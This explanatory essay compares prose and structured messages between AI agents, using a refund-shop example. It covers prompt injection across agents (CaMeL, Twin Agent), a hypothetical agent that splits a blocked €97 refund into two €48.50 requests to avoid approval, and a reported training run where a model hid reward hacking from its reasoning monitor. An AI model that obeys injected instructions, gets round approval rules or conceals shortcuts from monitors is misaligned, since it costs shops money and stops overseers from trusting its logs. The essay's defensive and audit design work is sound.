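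Separation within each agent can also fail when agents write to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary in its instructions to a messaging agent. The summary still contained a hostile entry from the database. Because the messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

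Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. For the refund, a call might look like this:

```
payments_agent(
  message   = "Refund the charge described in the variables.",
  variables = { "order_id": order_id, "charge_number": charge_number }
)
```

The receiving agent's planner reads only `message`. Software rejects the call if `message` depends on any tool's output, so the coordinator can't paste the customer's words into it. The contents of `variables` keep their tags when they pass to the next agent. These contents don't need closed types because the planner never reads them.

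Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, had rates of 1.5% and zero without CaMeL, so most of the 12.9% average came from the three older models.

The security gain for those two models may not justify the loss in task success. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two newest models, the drops were 13.4 and a further 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. The planners also needed a full schema for every tool's output, since they had to write code for results they would never read. MCP makes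 output schemas optional, so many existing tools may not provide one.

*Twin Agent*, by Hu and colleagues from the same Berkeley group as Jacob, takes a different approach. Its reading agent follows the acting agent's progress and sends short hints in ordinary prose. The software limits the length of each hint, to 100 characters on the bug-fixing tasks, and a detector blocks hints that look like injections.

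| What the acting agent gets from the bug report | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by the undefended agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0% | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Closed types (Jacob and colleagues) | 45.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Short hints (Hu and colleagues) | 62.5% | 61.2% | 0.0% |

The two groups used different agent software and different selections of bugs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the short hints seem to have recovered what the closed types lost. On AgentDojo, the average success rate also stayed about the same, although the rate on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

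The hints also let attackers send more information, since a hint of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can carry up to about 660 bits, 17 times as much as the refund message. Hu and colleagues designed an attack specifically for *Twin Agent*, and in a separate test it got the reading agent to copy hostile hints every time. In full runs, at least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the acting agent carried out the harmful action in 11 tasks (4.7%). None of those 11 attacks succeeded again in five repeat runs each, but a single success can be enough to delete a file.

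Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their design relies on the observation that short injections rarely work on the strongest current models, and a better attack could change that.

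## Which format leaves a better audit trail?

Structured messages leave a better record of what agents did, because software can search them, sort them and detect a missing approval. Prose can leave better clues to why the agents did it, but a person or another model has to interpret them. In either format, the reason an agent gives may not be what led to its decision.

### What an auditor has to do

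Suppose the shop's accounts show that it refunded both charges on order 7731, so the customer got her goods for free. An auditor has to find the relevant messages, prove who sent them, replay them in order and learn why an agent made both refunds.

Fields make messages easier to find. A search on `order_id` returns every message about order 7731, while a text search through prose misses "the order we discussed this morning". A2A's envelope helps only a little, because A2A has no standard field for an order number. Version 1.0 added a `ListTasks` request, which finds tasks by conversation or state. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that lost its task identifiers before this change also lost the work. But an auditor tracing an order would still have to know which conversation to look in.

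Proving who sent a message works the same way for prose and JSON. A name in a message is only a claim, so the receiving software has to check the sender's credentials or signature and store the result. Tracing the chain of requests behind an action is harder. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an outside service for a task another agent delegated to it. If the log contains only the call, the auditor can see which agent made it but not which agent started the work.

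An auditor can replay a simple exchange from timestamps alone. When several agents write at once, the auditor also needs to know which message each reply answers, so each reply should include that message's identifier.

The log should include failed attempts too. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval when refunds on one order exceed €50. The policy agent requests €97, a validator rejects it, and the agent then sends two requests for €48.50 each. If the log keeps only accepted messages, the auditor will see two ordinary refunds and no sign that the agent got round the rule. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case with a blocked email, and report that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and hand-offs as separate steps.

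### One wrong refund in two logs

Here is how the double refund might look if the agents wrote to each other in prose and the software added the times and names:

```
09:14  intake to policy     Customer was charged twice for order 7731, €48.50
                            each time, and wants both charges refunded.
09:15  policy to payments   Please refund the charges on order 7731. I wasn't
                            sure she should get both back, but her email says
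                            a manager has agreed to it.
09:16  payments to policy   All done, she'll have it by Friday.
```

With structured messages, the log for the same order might look like this:

```
time   id     parent  from      to        action    charge  cents  approval_id
09:14  m-201  none    intake    policy    report    1, 2    9700   null
09:15  m-202  m-201   policy    payments  refund    1       4850   null
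09:15  m-203  m-201   policy    payments  refund    2       4850   null
09:16  m-204  m-202   payments  policy    refunded  1       4850   null
09:16  m-205  m-203   payments  policy    refunded  2       4850   null
```

Each message also has a `reason` field with the value `duplicate_charge`, and `null` means that a field is empty.

| Auditor's question | Prose log | Structured log |
|---|---|---|
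| Which charges did the policy agent want refunded? | "The charges", probably both | Both, in separate requests |
| How much did the payments agent report refunding? | No amount given | €48.50 twice |
| Did a manager approve? | Only the email's reported claim | No approval attached |
| Did the policy agent have doubts? | Yes | No field for doubts |
| Why did it request both refunds? | It cites the email | Only `duplicate_charge` |
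| What did the email say? | Only the agents' versions | Only the agents' version |

The structured log shows where the refund went wrong. The policy agent sent two valid requests without an approval, and the payments agent carried them out. But the log would look the same whether the policy agent had repeated a request by accident, misread the complaint or obeyed an instruction hidden in the email.

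In the prose log, the policy agent mentions its doubt and the email's claim about a manager. This is a strong clue, because the auditor knows which sentence to look for and can ask the managers about it. But no rule required the policy agent to mention its doubt, and it might have written only "Please refund both charges on 7731".

Neither log contains the email or the full prompt that the policy agent received. Software may drop fields or add earlier conversation when it turns a message into a prompt, so the logged messages may differ from what the model read. Without the prompt, the auditor can't tell whether the customer claimed to have a manager's approval or the policy agent made that up.

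### Checking thousands of refunds

An auditor can easily read three messages, but a large shop may process thousands of refunds. With structured logs, ordinary code can add up the refunds on each order and list every total above €50 that has no approval. It would catch order 7731 even though each request was below the limit.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it contains. An empty field therefore gives an auditor more information than a missing one. For example, `"approval_id": null` shows that the policy agent attached no approval, but if the log has no such field, the auditor can't tell whether it did.

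Many existing logs lack information that an audit needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replayed stored agent runs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so the software couldn't apply rules that depended on earlier events and could only flag risky types of action.

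Another model can read prose logs, but it may overlook or misread things. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that on Who&When, a collection of logs from agent teams that failed, the best of three early methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer models may do better, and spotting a missing approval is easier than finding the cause of a failure. The figure doesn't compare prose with structured logs, so it only shows that a model's reading of a log needs checking.

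Most real logs mix the two formats. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe agent logs as semi-structured. Software sets the identifiers and the links between steps, while the questions, retrieved documents and model replies are mostly free text. They conclude that a detailed log can still lack the evidence an auditor needs, and that records with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing.

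Even with a complete log, reviewers also have to work out which actions, files and checks support a particular conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*. Their system, demonstrated on data-analysis and coding tasks, builds a graph that connects each claim to its evidence. In the shop, such a graph could connect "a manager has agreed" to the email and show that no approval record supports it.

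### UpFormat

UpFormat is a message format that keeps the state of the work separate from its content. Three employees of the freelance marketplace Upwork, Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich, in *From Black Box to Data Contract*, published it in November 2025. A message about the refund might look like this:

```
{
  "messageId": "m-202",
  "threadId": "order-7731",
  "parentMessageId": "m-201",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:15:00Z",
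  "state": "needsHumanDecision",
  "payload": { "action": "refund", "order_id": 7731, "charges": [1, 2] },
  "explanation": "The customer wants both charges back and says a manager
                  agreed, but I can't find an approval."
}
```

The first three fields let an auditor find the message and place it in sequence. The state is one of six: submitted, waiting, completed, failed, needing a human decision, or offering an optional follow-up. The payload can be JSON or prose, and the explanation is free text. An optional extension stores the agent's reasoning, questions, confidence and the alternatives it considered.

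Rajagopal and colleagues want to avoid making one model guess from another's reply whether the other is stuck. An agent that writes "I think this might need escalation" may be unable to continue or may only be making a suggestion. In UpFormat, the model fills in fields such as whether it can proceed and how confident it is, and ordinary code then sets the state. In their example, a confidence below 0.5 always sends the case to a person, even if the model marked that it could proceed. If the model's output fails validation, the model has to fix it, ask for a person or report that it can't do the task, and code turns that choice into a state.

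This gives the auditor an exact explanation for one step. If the confidence was 0.45, the threshold sent the refund to a person. The auditor can't tell from the log why the model gave 0.45, and Rajagopal and colleagues note that the same prompt might produce 0.52 in another run. Two identical complaints could therefore end differently, one going to a person and the other straight to payment, though the log would show where they diverged.

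The core fields don't include a sender, a recipient or an approval, so the shop would have to add them or get them from another protocol, such as A2A. The format also allows only one parent per message, but an agent that merges several branches relies on several messages. The case for UpFormat rests on its design for now, because Rajagopal and colleagues leave a comparison with other formats to future work, including how accurately agents escalate cases and how easily developers can debug the system.

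### When another company runs the agent

If an outside company runs the payments agent, the shop can log the messages, the task's states and the final result, but not which tools the agent called, which records it read or how it planned the work, because A2A lets agents keep those details private. If a task is marked completed but the money went to the wrong card, the shop can prove what it requested but needs the payments company's records to find out what happened after that.

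Roitman recommends that every A2A server write a structured audit record for each interaction. The example record has fields for the time, the verified identity of the calling agent, the agent it called, the skill and permissions it used, and the outcome. Other identifiers link the task to the one that led to it and to the whole workflow. Two companies could use these fields to match their logs after a dispute.

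Roitman's text also calls for a description of the task, but the example record has no field for that or for the message. An auditor could learn from such a record that the policy agent used the refund skill twice and had permission to do so, but not which charges it named.

Sometimes only the text survives, for example after someone pastes an agent's output into a report without the names and times. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes having software slightly shift each agent's word choices, as it writes, according to that agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which passage.

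Nian and colleagues report that this method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in teams of four to six agents. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method needs some freedom to choose words, so it would probably work better on long prose than on a refund message made of closed types.

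### Protecting the log from changes

If someone can secretly edit the log, it is weak evidence in any format. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it |
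| 3 | Signed. Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

In a hash chain, each entry stores a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch. This works equally well for prose and JSON because the software calculates the fingerprint from the stored characters, regardless of their meaning. The chain therefore preserves false statements as well as true ones, and a signed log can prove that the policy agent wrote that a manager had agreed, but not that a manager actually agreed.

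Such protection needn't slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identified the agent that made each call but not the full chain of requests behind it. Few systems have such protection, and only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues compared provided any record that reveals tampering.

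### Why a stated reason may be wrong

Software can store the policy agent's explanation word for word, but that explanation may not accurately describe why the agent acted, because models sometimes give plausible reasons for decisions they reached in another way. Critics usually raise this objection against readable prose, but it also applies to structured fields such as `"reason": "duplicate_charge"`, because the same model writes them.

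A training accident at Google shows how far a model's written reasoning can differ from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (satisfying the grader without doing the task properly) was also applied to the model's reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

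In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. But the run was small, didn't contribute to any released model, and concerned one model's reasoning rather than messages between agents, so it can't show how often agents give each other misleading reasons. Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was useful but incomplete evidence.

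Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to its report as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers who tune their own agents should probably be equally careful with explanation fields. If they reward explanations for sounding compliant, the agents may learn to write compliant explanations without changing what they do. Messages in either format can also carry hidden content that another agent understands but that looks harmless to an auditor.

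An auditor can test a stated reason by rerunning the decision. If the shop has stored the full prompt, the model version and the settings, the auditor can run the policy agent with and without the sentence about the manager. If the agent requested both refunds in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 1 of 20 without it, that would be much better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation. The test takes many runs because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and it becomes impossible if the provider withdraws the model.

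### Legal duties and standards

The main legal duty in the European Union comes from Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime [European Commission, *Article 12*]. The records must help identify risks and major changes to the system and let companies monitor it in use [Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*].

This duty doesn't apply yet. For stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit assessment, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it applies from 2 August 2028. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates won't move even if technical standards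 are late.

A system that refunds duplicate charges probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list doesn't cover ordinary refunds. An agent that decides whether a customer may pay in instalments might be, since the list includes assessments of creditworthiness.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require either prose or structured messages. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is one interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. If it's right, companies will also have to record hand-offs and human approvals, which is easier if each has its own field.

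Two technical standards are meant to support Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, covers requirements for logs and a common model for the information in them. Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), neither was final in early June 2026. The international standard had only just reached its final draft. An undated ISO page lists it as under publication.

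Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text). Companies that use such systems have a similar six-month duty, according to compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. Prose logs are likely to contain more personal information than a schema would allow, such as the customer's mood or her trouble with the bank. A shop could delete the prose sooner than the refund fields, but it would then lose the clues to why an agent acted.

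## How should a message be divided between fields and prose?

It makes sense to choose a format separately for each hand-off, and then for each field, rather than once for the whole system. In the shop, the intake agent reads emails from strangers, so its reports need tight limits, while an employee who takes over a difficult case needs a full account in prose. Within one hand-off, the amount can be a number and the agent's doubts about it can be a sentence.

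### Six steps for each hand-off

1. List what the receiver may do, including which other agents it can write to.
2. Mark everything that came from outsiders. A summary of an email counts too.
3. Put whatever triggers an action into closed types, and have code compare the values with stored records.
4. Keep explanations in prose, but send them only where they can't trigger an action, such as a log or an employee's screen.
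5. Give the sender a way to report that a case doesn't fit.
6. Decide who answers questions, and in what format.

*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that a short message can omit what the next agent needs. In its tests, the useful part of a message was usually the proposed action together with the facts that make it reliable. When agents passed on only a finished plan or critique, they ran for more turns, apparently because the messages no longer contained the cues to stop.

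Messages should also name who has to resolve an open problem. In the main tests by Sun and colleagues, forbidden actions were most common, at 60.8%, when the hand-off left an unnamed later agent to resolve a missing approval.

### The refund system, redesigned

In the new system, the intake agent reads the email but has no tools. Following the privilege separation described earlier, the policy agent never reads the email. It reads the intake agent's report and only the numbers, dates and fixed status values from the shop's records, since a customer could hide an instruction in a name or delivery note. Ordinary code replaces the payments agent, because a model has nothing to interpret when the order, charge and refund amount are known.

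The intake agent's report has this schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "schema_version":   { "const": 3 },
    "order_id":         { "type": ["integer", "null"],
                          "minimum": 1, "maximum": 99999 },
    "complaint":        { "enum": ["duplicate_charge", "not_delivered",
                                   "damaged", "other"] },
    "original_card_ok": { "enum": ["yes", "no", "not_mentioned"] },
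    "left_out":         { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["schema_version", "order_id", "complaint",
               "original_card_ok", "left_out"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The agent sets `left_out` to true if the email contains a request or an important fact that the other fields can't express. The policy agent's decision has a longer schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
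    "schema_version": { "const": 3 },
    "status":         { "enum": ["pay", "hold", "refuse", "does_not_fit"] },
    "order_id":       { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 99999 },
    "charge_number":  { "type": ["integer", "null"],
                        "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10 },
    "amount_cents":   { "type": ["integer", "null"],
                        "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 },
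    "currency":       { "const": "EUR" },
    "reason":         { "enum": ["duplicate_charge", "not_delivered",
                                 "damaged", "other"] },
    "waiting_for":    { "enum": ["nothing", "manager_approval",
                                 "returned_goods", "customer_reply"] },
    "owner":          { "enum": ["nobody", "manager", "warehouse",
                                 "support_team"] },
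    "meanwhile":      { "enum": ["do_nothing", "tell_customer"] }
  },
  "required": ["schema_version", "status", "order_id", "charge_number",
               "amount_cents", "currency", "reason", "waiting_for",
               "owner", "meanwhile"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `status`, `waiting_for`, `owner` and `meanwhile` fields correspond to the four that Sun and colleagues restored in damaged hand-offs.

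Software adds an envelope to each message with the sender, the time, the message's identifier and the identifier of the message it answers. Before filling in the fields, each agent writes a note of up to 500 characters. The software stores the note under the message's identifier and shows it to employees next to the original email, but no agent receives it.

The validator applies three rules to the intake report:

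1. It must fit the schema. If it doesn't, the agent gets an error code without the rejected text and may try twice more before the case goes to an employee.
2. The order must belong to the customer account that sent the email.
3. The case goes straight to an employee if `order_id` is empty, `complaint` is `other`, `original_card_ok` is `no` or `left_out` is true.

It applies six more to the policy agent's decision:

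4. The decision must fit its schema, with the same limit on retries, and name the same order as the report.
5. Code pays only if `status` is `pay`, `waiting_for` is `nothing`, and the charge and amount are filled in. A `does_not_fit` goes to an employee.
6. The amount can't exceed the part of the charge that the shop hasn't yet refunded.
7. The reason must match the records. For `duplicate_charge`, there must be two settled charges of the same amount, no refund of either, and payments that exceed the price of the order. For `not_delivered`, the courier must have no record of a delivery. Records can't confirm `damaged` or `other`, so an employee decides.
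8. If refunds on the order would total more than €50, code looks for a manager's approval in the shop's records and holds the payment until it finds one.
9. The money can go only to the card that paid.

The old `skip_if_refunded` field is gone because the validator now always checks for earlier refunds. The schemas also have no approval field, so an agent can't claim an approval that doesn't exist.

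If the policy agent needs to know more about the email, the software can have the intake agent fill in its form again rather than answer in prose, which would let the customer's words reach the policy agent. Managers answer questions about the shop's rules, and employees write to customers.

### An ordinary refund

The customer with the duplicate charge writes in, and the intake agent reports:

```
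{ "schema_version": 3, "order_id": 7731, "complaint": "duplicate_charge",
  "original_card_ok": "not_mentioned", "left_out": false }
```

Code confirms that the order is hers and gives the policy agent the relevant records: a price of €48.50, two settled charges of €48.50 and no refunds. The policy agent decides:

```
{ "schema_version": 3, "status": "pay", "order_id": 7731,
  "charge_number": 2, "amount_cents": 4850, "currency": "EUR",
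  "reason": "duplicate_charge", "waiting_for": "nothing",
  "owner": "nobody", "meanwhile": "do_nothing" }
```

The validator finds no problem. Code looks up the payments company's own identifier for the second charge and refunds the charge. The log stores both messages, the notes, the prompts and the result of each rule.

If the email had contained a hidden instruction to refund both charges, the second refund would have failed because the shop had already refunded one of the charges. A hidden instruction could still make the intake agent set `left_out` to false and keep an unusual case away from employees.

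The validator's rules almost fully determine the decision for duplicate charges, so the shop might need the policy agent only for other complaints.

### A request that the schema didn't foresee

Another customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a shirt. She likes it so much that she says the shop can keep the extra payment and send a second shirt to her sister. Neither schema has a field for this request. The intake agent reports a duplicate charge, sets `left_out` to true and explains the request in its note.

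Rule 3 sends the case to an employee before the policy agent sees it. The employee reads the email, checks whether the shirt is in stock and asks for the sister's address. The customer may wait a day instead of a minute, but she gets what she wanted.

If the intake agent overlooks the request and leaves `left_out` at false, the shop refunds €48.50 and the customer has to order the second shirt herself. A refund to a cancelled card could be harder to sort out, so the card has its own field. If second-shirt requests become common, the shop can add an option for them in version 4.

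### What each field does and costs

| Field | Failure it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Misunderstandings between old and new versions | Everyone has to update together |
| `order_id` | Confused orders, and records that are hard to search | The model may copy it incorrectly, so code needs access to the order database |
| `complaint`, `reason` | Smuggled instructions and vague wording | Detail is lost, and an agent may force a case into the wrong category |
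| `original_card_ok` | A lost fact that changes where the money should go | One more question about every email, usually with no answer |
| `left_out` | Misunderstandings due to missing fields | Employees' time, including for false alarms |
| `status` | A warning that weakens as agents pass it on | A mistaken hold delays a valid refund |
| `charge_number` | Confusion over which charge to refund | Both sides need the same numbered list |
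| `amount_cents` | Errors, since code can compare it with the charge | A copying mistake can block a correct refund |
| `currency` | Confusion over units | Selling in dollars requires a new schema version |
| `waiting_for` | A lost condition | Each new kind of condition needs a new value |
| `owner` | A problem that nobody resolves | The list must follow staff changes |
| `meanwhile` | Agents that improvise during a hold | Extra tokens in every message |
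| Envelope | An audit trail without senders or order of events | Storage |
| Note, stored separately | An audit trail without reasons | More tokens and personal data, and the stated reason may be wrong |

### Choosing a format for other hand-offs

Four conditions matter most for other systems. A source counts as trusted here only if its message contains no outsider's words, even in summary. A model counts as strong if it has done well on similar work, including in tests with hostile text. Harm is high if a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

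| Source | Receiving model | Task | Harm | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Either | Routine | High | Closed types, checked against records. Prose goes only to the log and employees |
| Outsider | Either | New | High | A closed `does_not_fit` signal. A person reads the original and decides |
| Outsider | Strong | Either | Low | Short prose, if the receiver has no harmful tools |
| Outsider | Weak | Either | Low | Closed types where possible |
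| Trusted | Either | Routine | High | Closed types for the action, with a prose explanation for the log |
| Trusted | Either | New | High | Prose to work out a plan, closed types to carry it out, and a person's approval in between |
| Trusted | Strong | Either | Low | Prose with an instruction to copy names and numbers exactly |
| Trusted | Weak | Either | Low | The same prose for a few hops, JSON with fixed keys for long chains |

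The table covers all sixteen combinations, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. The high-harm rows depend mainly on what code can enforce, so they should remain valid as models change. The last two rows depend on Zeng's relay tests and are less certain.

### Brittle schemas and overgrown notes

Critics of structured messages object that schemas are brittle and slow to change. Yuan and colleagues argue that older agent languages such as KQML and FIPA ACL were often too rigid for open-ended environments. The refund schema has a similar weakness. If the shop starts selling concert tickets, someone has to add a refund reason for cancelled concerts, a rule to check it and an explanation in the agents' prompts. If another company also uses the schema, these changes may take weeks.

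The `left_out` field lets the shop keep working in the meantime, but employees have to handle the complaints that don't fit, which is 100 a month if they make up 5% of 2,000. If 40% don't fit, the shop would do better with an agent that reads the emails and drafts replies in prose for an employee to approve. The objection is therefore strong for varied or new work but weaker for refunds, which need the same few values whatever the shop sells.

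Another objection is that free-text fields tend to fill up with whatever the schema omits. A developer in a hurry may find it easier to have an agent write "hold until the shirt is back" in a `note` field than to change a schema shared by two companies. After a few such shortcuts, the receiver has to read the notes to do its job, and the closed fields no longer determine what happens.

In the redesigned system, notes can neither trigger nor stop a payment. If the policy agent writes a condition in its note and sets `status` to `pay`, the shop pays. Banning notes wouldn't solve this, because the agent would then have nowhere to state the condition. Someone should therefore read a sample of the notes regularly and look for conditions that need a field. A model can help as long as its findings go only to an employee.

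### Agents that negotiate their own format

Another response to brittle schemas is to let agents change the format as they go. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, an early system of this kind. Its agents use programs written by people for the most frequent exchanges and prose for rare ones. For exchanges in between, they use structured data that programs written by the models can process. If a program fails, the agents can return to prose.

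When two agents agree on a format, they describe it in a plain-text protocol document. Each later message includes the document's hash and a list of places to download it. An agent that doesn't know the format can download the document, check that the hash matches, and either have its model handle the message or write a program to handle messages in that format.

In a demonstration, a tour company's agent asked a weather agent for London's forecast. After several exchanges in prose, they agreed that each request would contain a location and a date, and each reply would contain the temperature, the rainfall and one of four weather conditions. Each agent then wrote a program for its side. The negotiation and programming cost $0.043, while an exchange in prose cost $0.020 on average, so the format paid for itself on the third use.

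Marro and colleagues also ran 1,000 requests through a network of 100 agents. The run cost $36.23 with prose and $7.67 with Agora. Some agents sent far more requests than others, which favours reusable programs. The lower cost also doesn't show that the answers were equally good. In August 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology* judged that proposals like Agora were still at a very early stage and might not be widely accepted.

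In 2026, Lee tested negotiated formats on a harder task, in which agents for two companies bargained over five terms of a purchase, such as price and level of support. In the main pairing, the agents agreed on a schema in 121 of 135 dialogues but reached a deal in only 9, and 106 ended in deadlock. The low cost of these dialogues, mentioned earlier, was therefore partly due to the agents giving up sooner.

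The negotiation over format probably didn't cause the bargaining to fail. Agents that used English throughout reached a deal in 1 of 118 dialogues, and agents with a ready-made schema reached a deal in none of 112. Both models were small and had reasoning switched off, and a third of the planned tasks had no acceptable deal.

Lee also calculated how long a conversation must last before a negotiated format pays for itself:

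N = C / (c × (1 − d))

For one of the two companies, the negotiation cost as much as about 3.6 turns in English, and each turn in the shorter notation cost 94.9% as much as an English turn. With a saving of 5.1% per turn, it would take 3.6/0.051, or about 70 turns, to break even, while the English dialogues averaged 17.6. The lowest break-even point Lee calculated was about 20 turns, for the other company. That figure assumes a 99% chance that the provider bills the earlier conversation at its lower rate for stored prompts, and it counts only dialogues in which the agents agreed on a schema.

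The same formula explains why Agora's weather format paid off so quickly. Once programs had replaced the models in the exchange, d was close to zero, and N was 0.043/0.020, or just over 2. Lee's agents still needed a model to read and write every message, so the new notation saved only about 5% per turn. An agreed format saves much more when ordinary code can handle the messages instead of a model.

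*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, by researchers at Cisco, proposes that agents choose a published schema instead of inventing one. One agent lists the schemas it supports, the other picks one, and both use that version. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the software sends a formal query.

On general-knowledge questions with more than one possible meaning, Claude Sonnet answered 35% correctly when it had to guess, 44% when it could choose to ask in prose, and 52% with formal queries. On flight requests that didn't name an airline, the scores were 0%, 67% and 72%.

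They then hid the list of possible values but kept the queries. On a sample of the ambiguous questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, but on the flight requests it stayed at 72%. An agent can notice a missing airline without a list, but it may need one to notice that a question has several meanings. The shop can therefore show the policy agent both charges before the agent decides whether anything is unclear. The gains may be smaller in practice, because the queries were all answered correctly by a program that knew the intended meaning, and customers won't always answer correctly.

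Negotiated formats also create a security problem, because a model may read a protocol document from another company and write a program from it. The hash proves that nobody has changed the document, but not that it is harmless. For refunds, agents could propose new fields, and an employee could approve each one before any code acts on it.

### Testing the format alone

A fair test of a message format keeps the model, the task, the agents' tools and which agents can write to each other the same. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) came close to this. Each of 25 agents received an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Agents could write only to their neighbours in a fixed network, so they had to relay messages to reach the agent with the right key and then return the decoded text. They used the same sending tool with either typed fields or free text.

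Free text raised the average success rate for 7 of 11 models and lowered it for 4. In a chain network, for example, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55% of the time with typed messages and 96% with free text. In a network of two connected groups, switching from typed messages to free text lowered Gemma4-31B's success rate from 100% to 83%. Typed messages also let code identify each misdirected, dropped or repeated message.

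But the formats also differed in what they could convey. A free-text request could include instructions for the whole route, while the typed messages had only a few fixed fields. Kostromin and colleagues ran each combination just three times, and some results varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 48% with free text in a star-shaped network, with a standard deviation of 42 points.

Other experiments change more than the format. In *MASBench*, typed messages reduced the tokens exchanged on reasoning questions by 45% to 73%, but they also came with the rules described earlier about asking questions.

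The shop could separate the effect of the format from that of the validator by testing four versions of its old system, in which a payments agent still read the messages:

| Version | Message to the payments agent | Checks against records |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prose | No |
| B | Closed types | No |
| C | Prose | Yes |
| D | Closed types | Yes |

Comparing A with B and C with D shows the effect of the format, while comparing A with C and B with D shows the effect of the checks. The checks should test the payment the agent is about to make, so that they work the same way for both formats.

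The test emails should include ordinary complaints, requests that don't fit the schema and hostile instructions written for each format. The shop should count wrong refunds, successful attacks, unusual cases that reach an employee and cases that an auditor can reconstruct. If code writes the messages from the same facts, the test measures how well agents read each format. If the agents write the messages, it also measures what they leave out.

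Some details can tilt the result:

- The agent that writes the message shouldn't know how the test will score the receiver. In *After the Fix* (2026), a comparison of ways to hand over earlier work, the writer saw neither the receiver's request nor its score, and the receiver got the same shared state in every version.
- Invalid messages must count. Zeng passed them on and scored them as they were. If a tester discards them, JSON will look more reliable than it is.
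- Each format needs the same amount of prompt tuning, since structured teams in *MAS-PromptBench* started behind and gained more from it. The final test should use new emails.
- Someone should read a few complete logs from each version. In Lee's first run, the software had inserted a ready-made schema where the agents were supposed to negotiate one, and Lee had to repeat that part.

Testing every version on the same emails makes differences easier to detect, because the shop can look only at emails where the results differ. Suppose that, out of 500 emails, 30 go wrong only in prose and 15 only with closed types. If the formats were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Repeating the test on several days would show how much the models vary from run to run.

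The shop would also need to repeat the test when it changes models. Across the four networks in *CypherMAS*, Qwen3.6-27B averaged 73% with typed messages and 67% with free text. Its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 83% with typed messages and 97% with free text.
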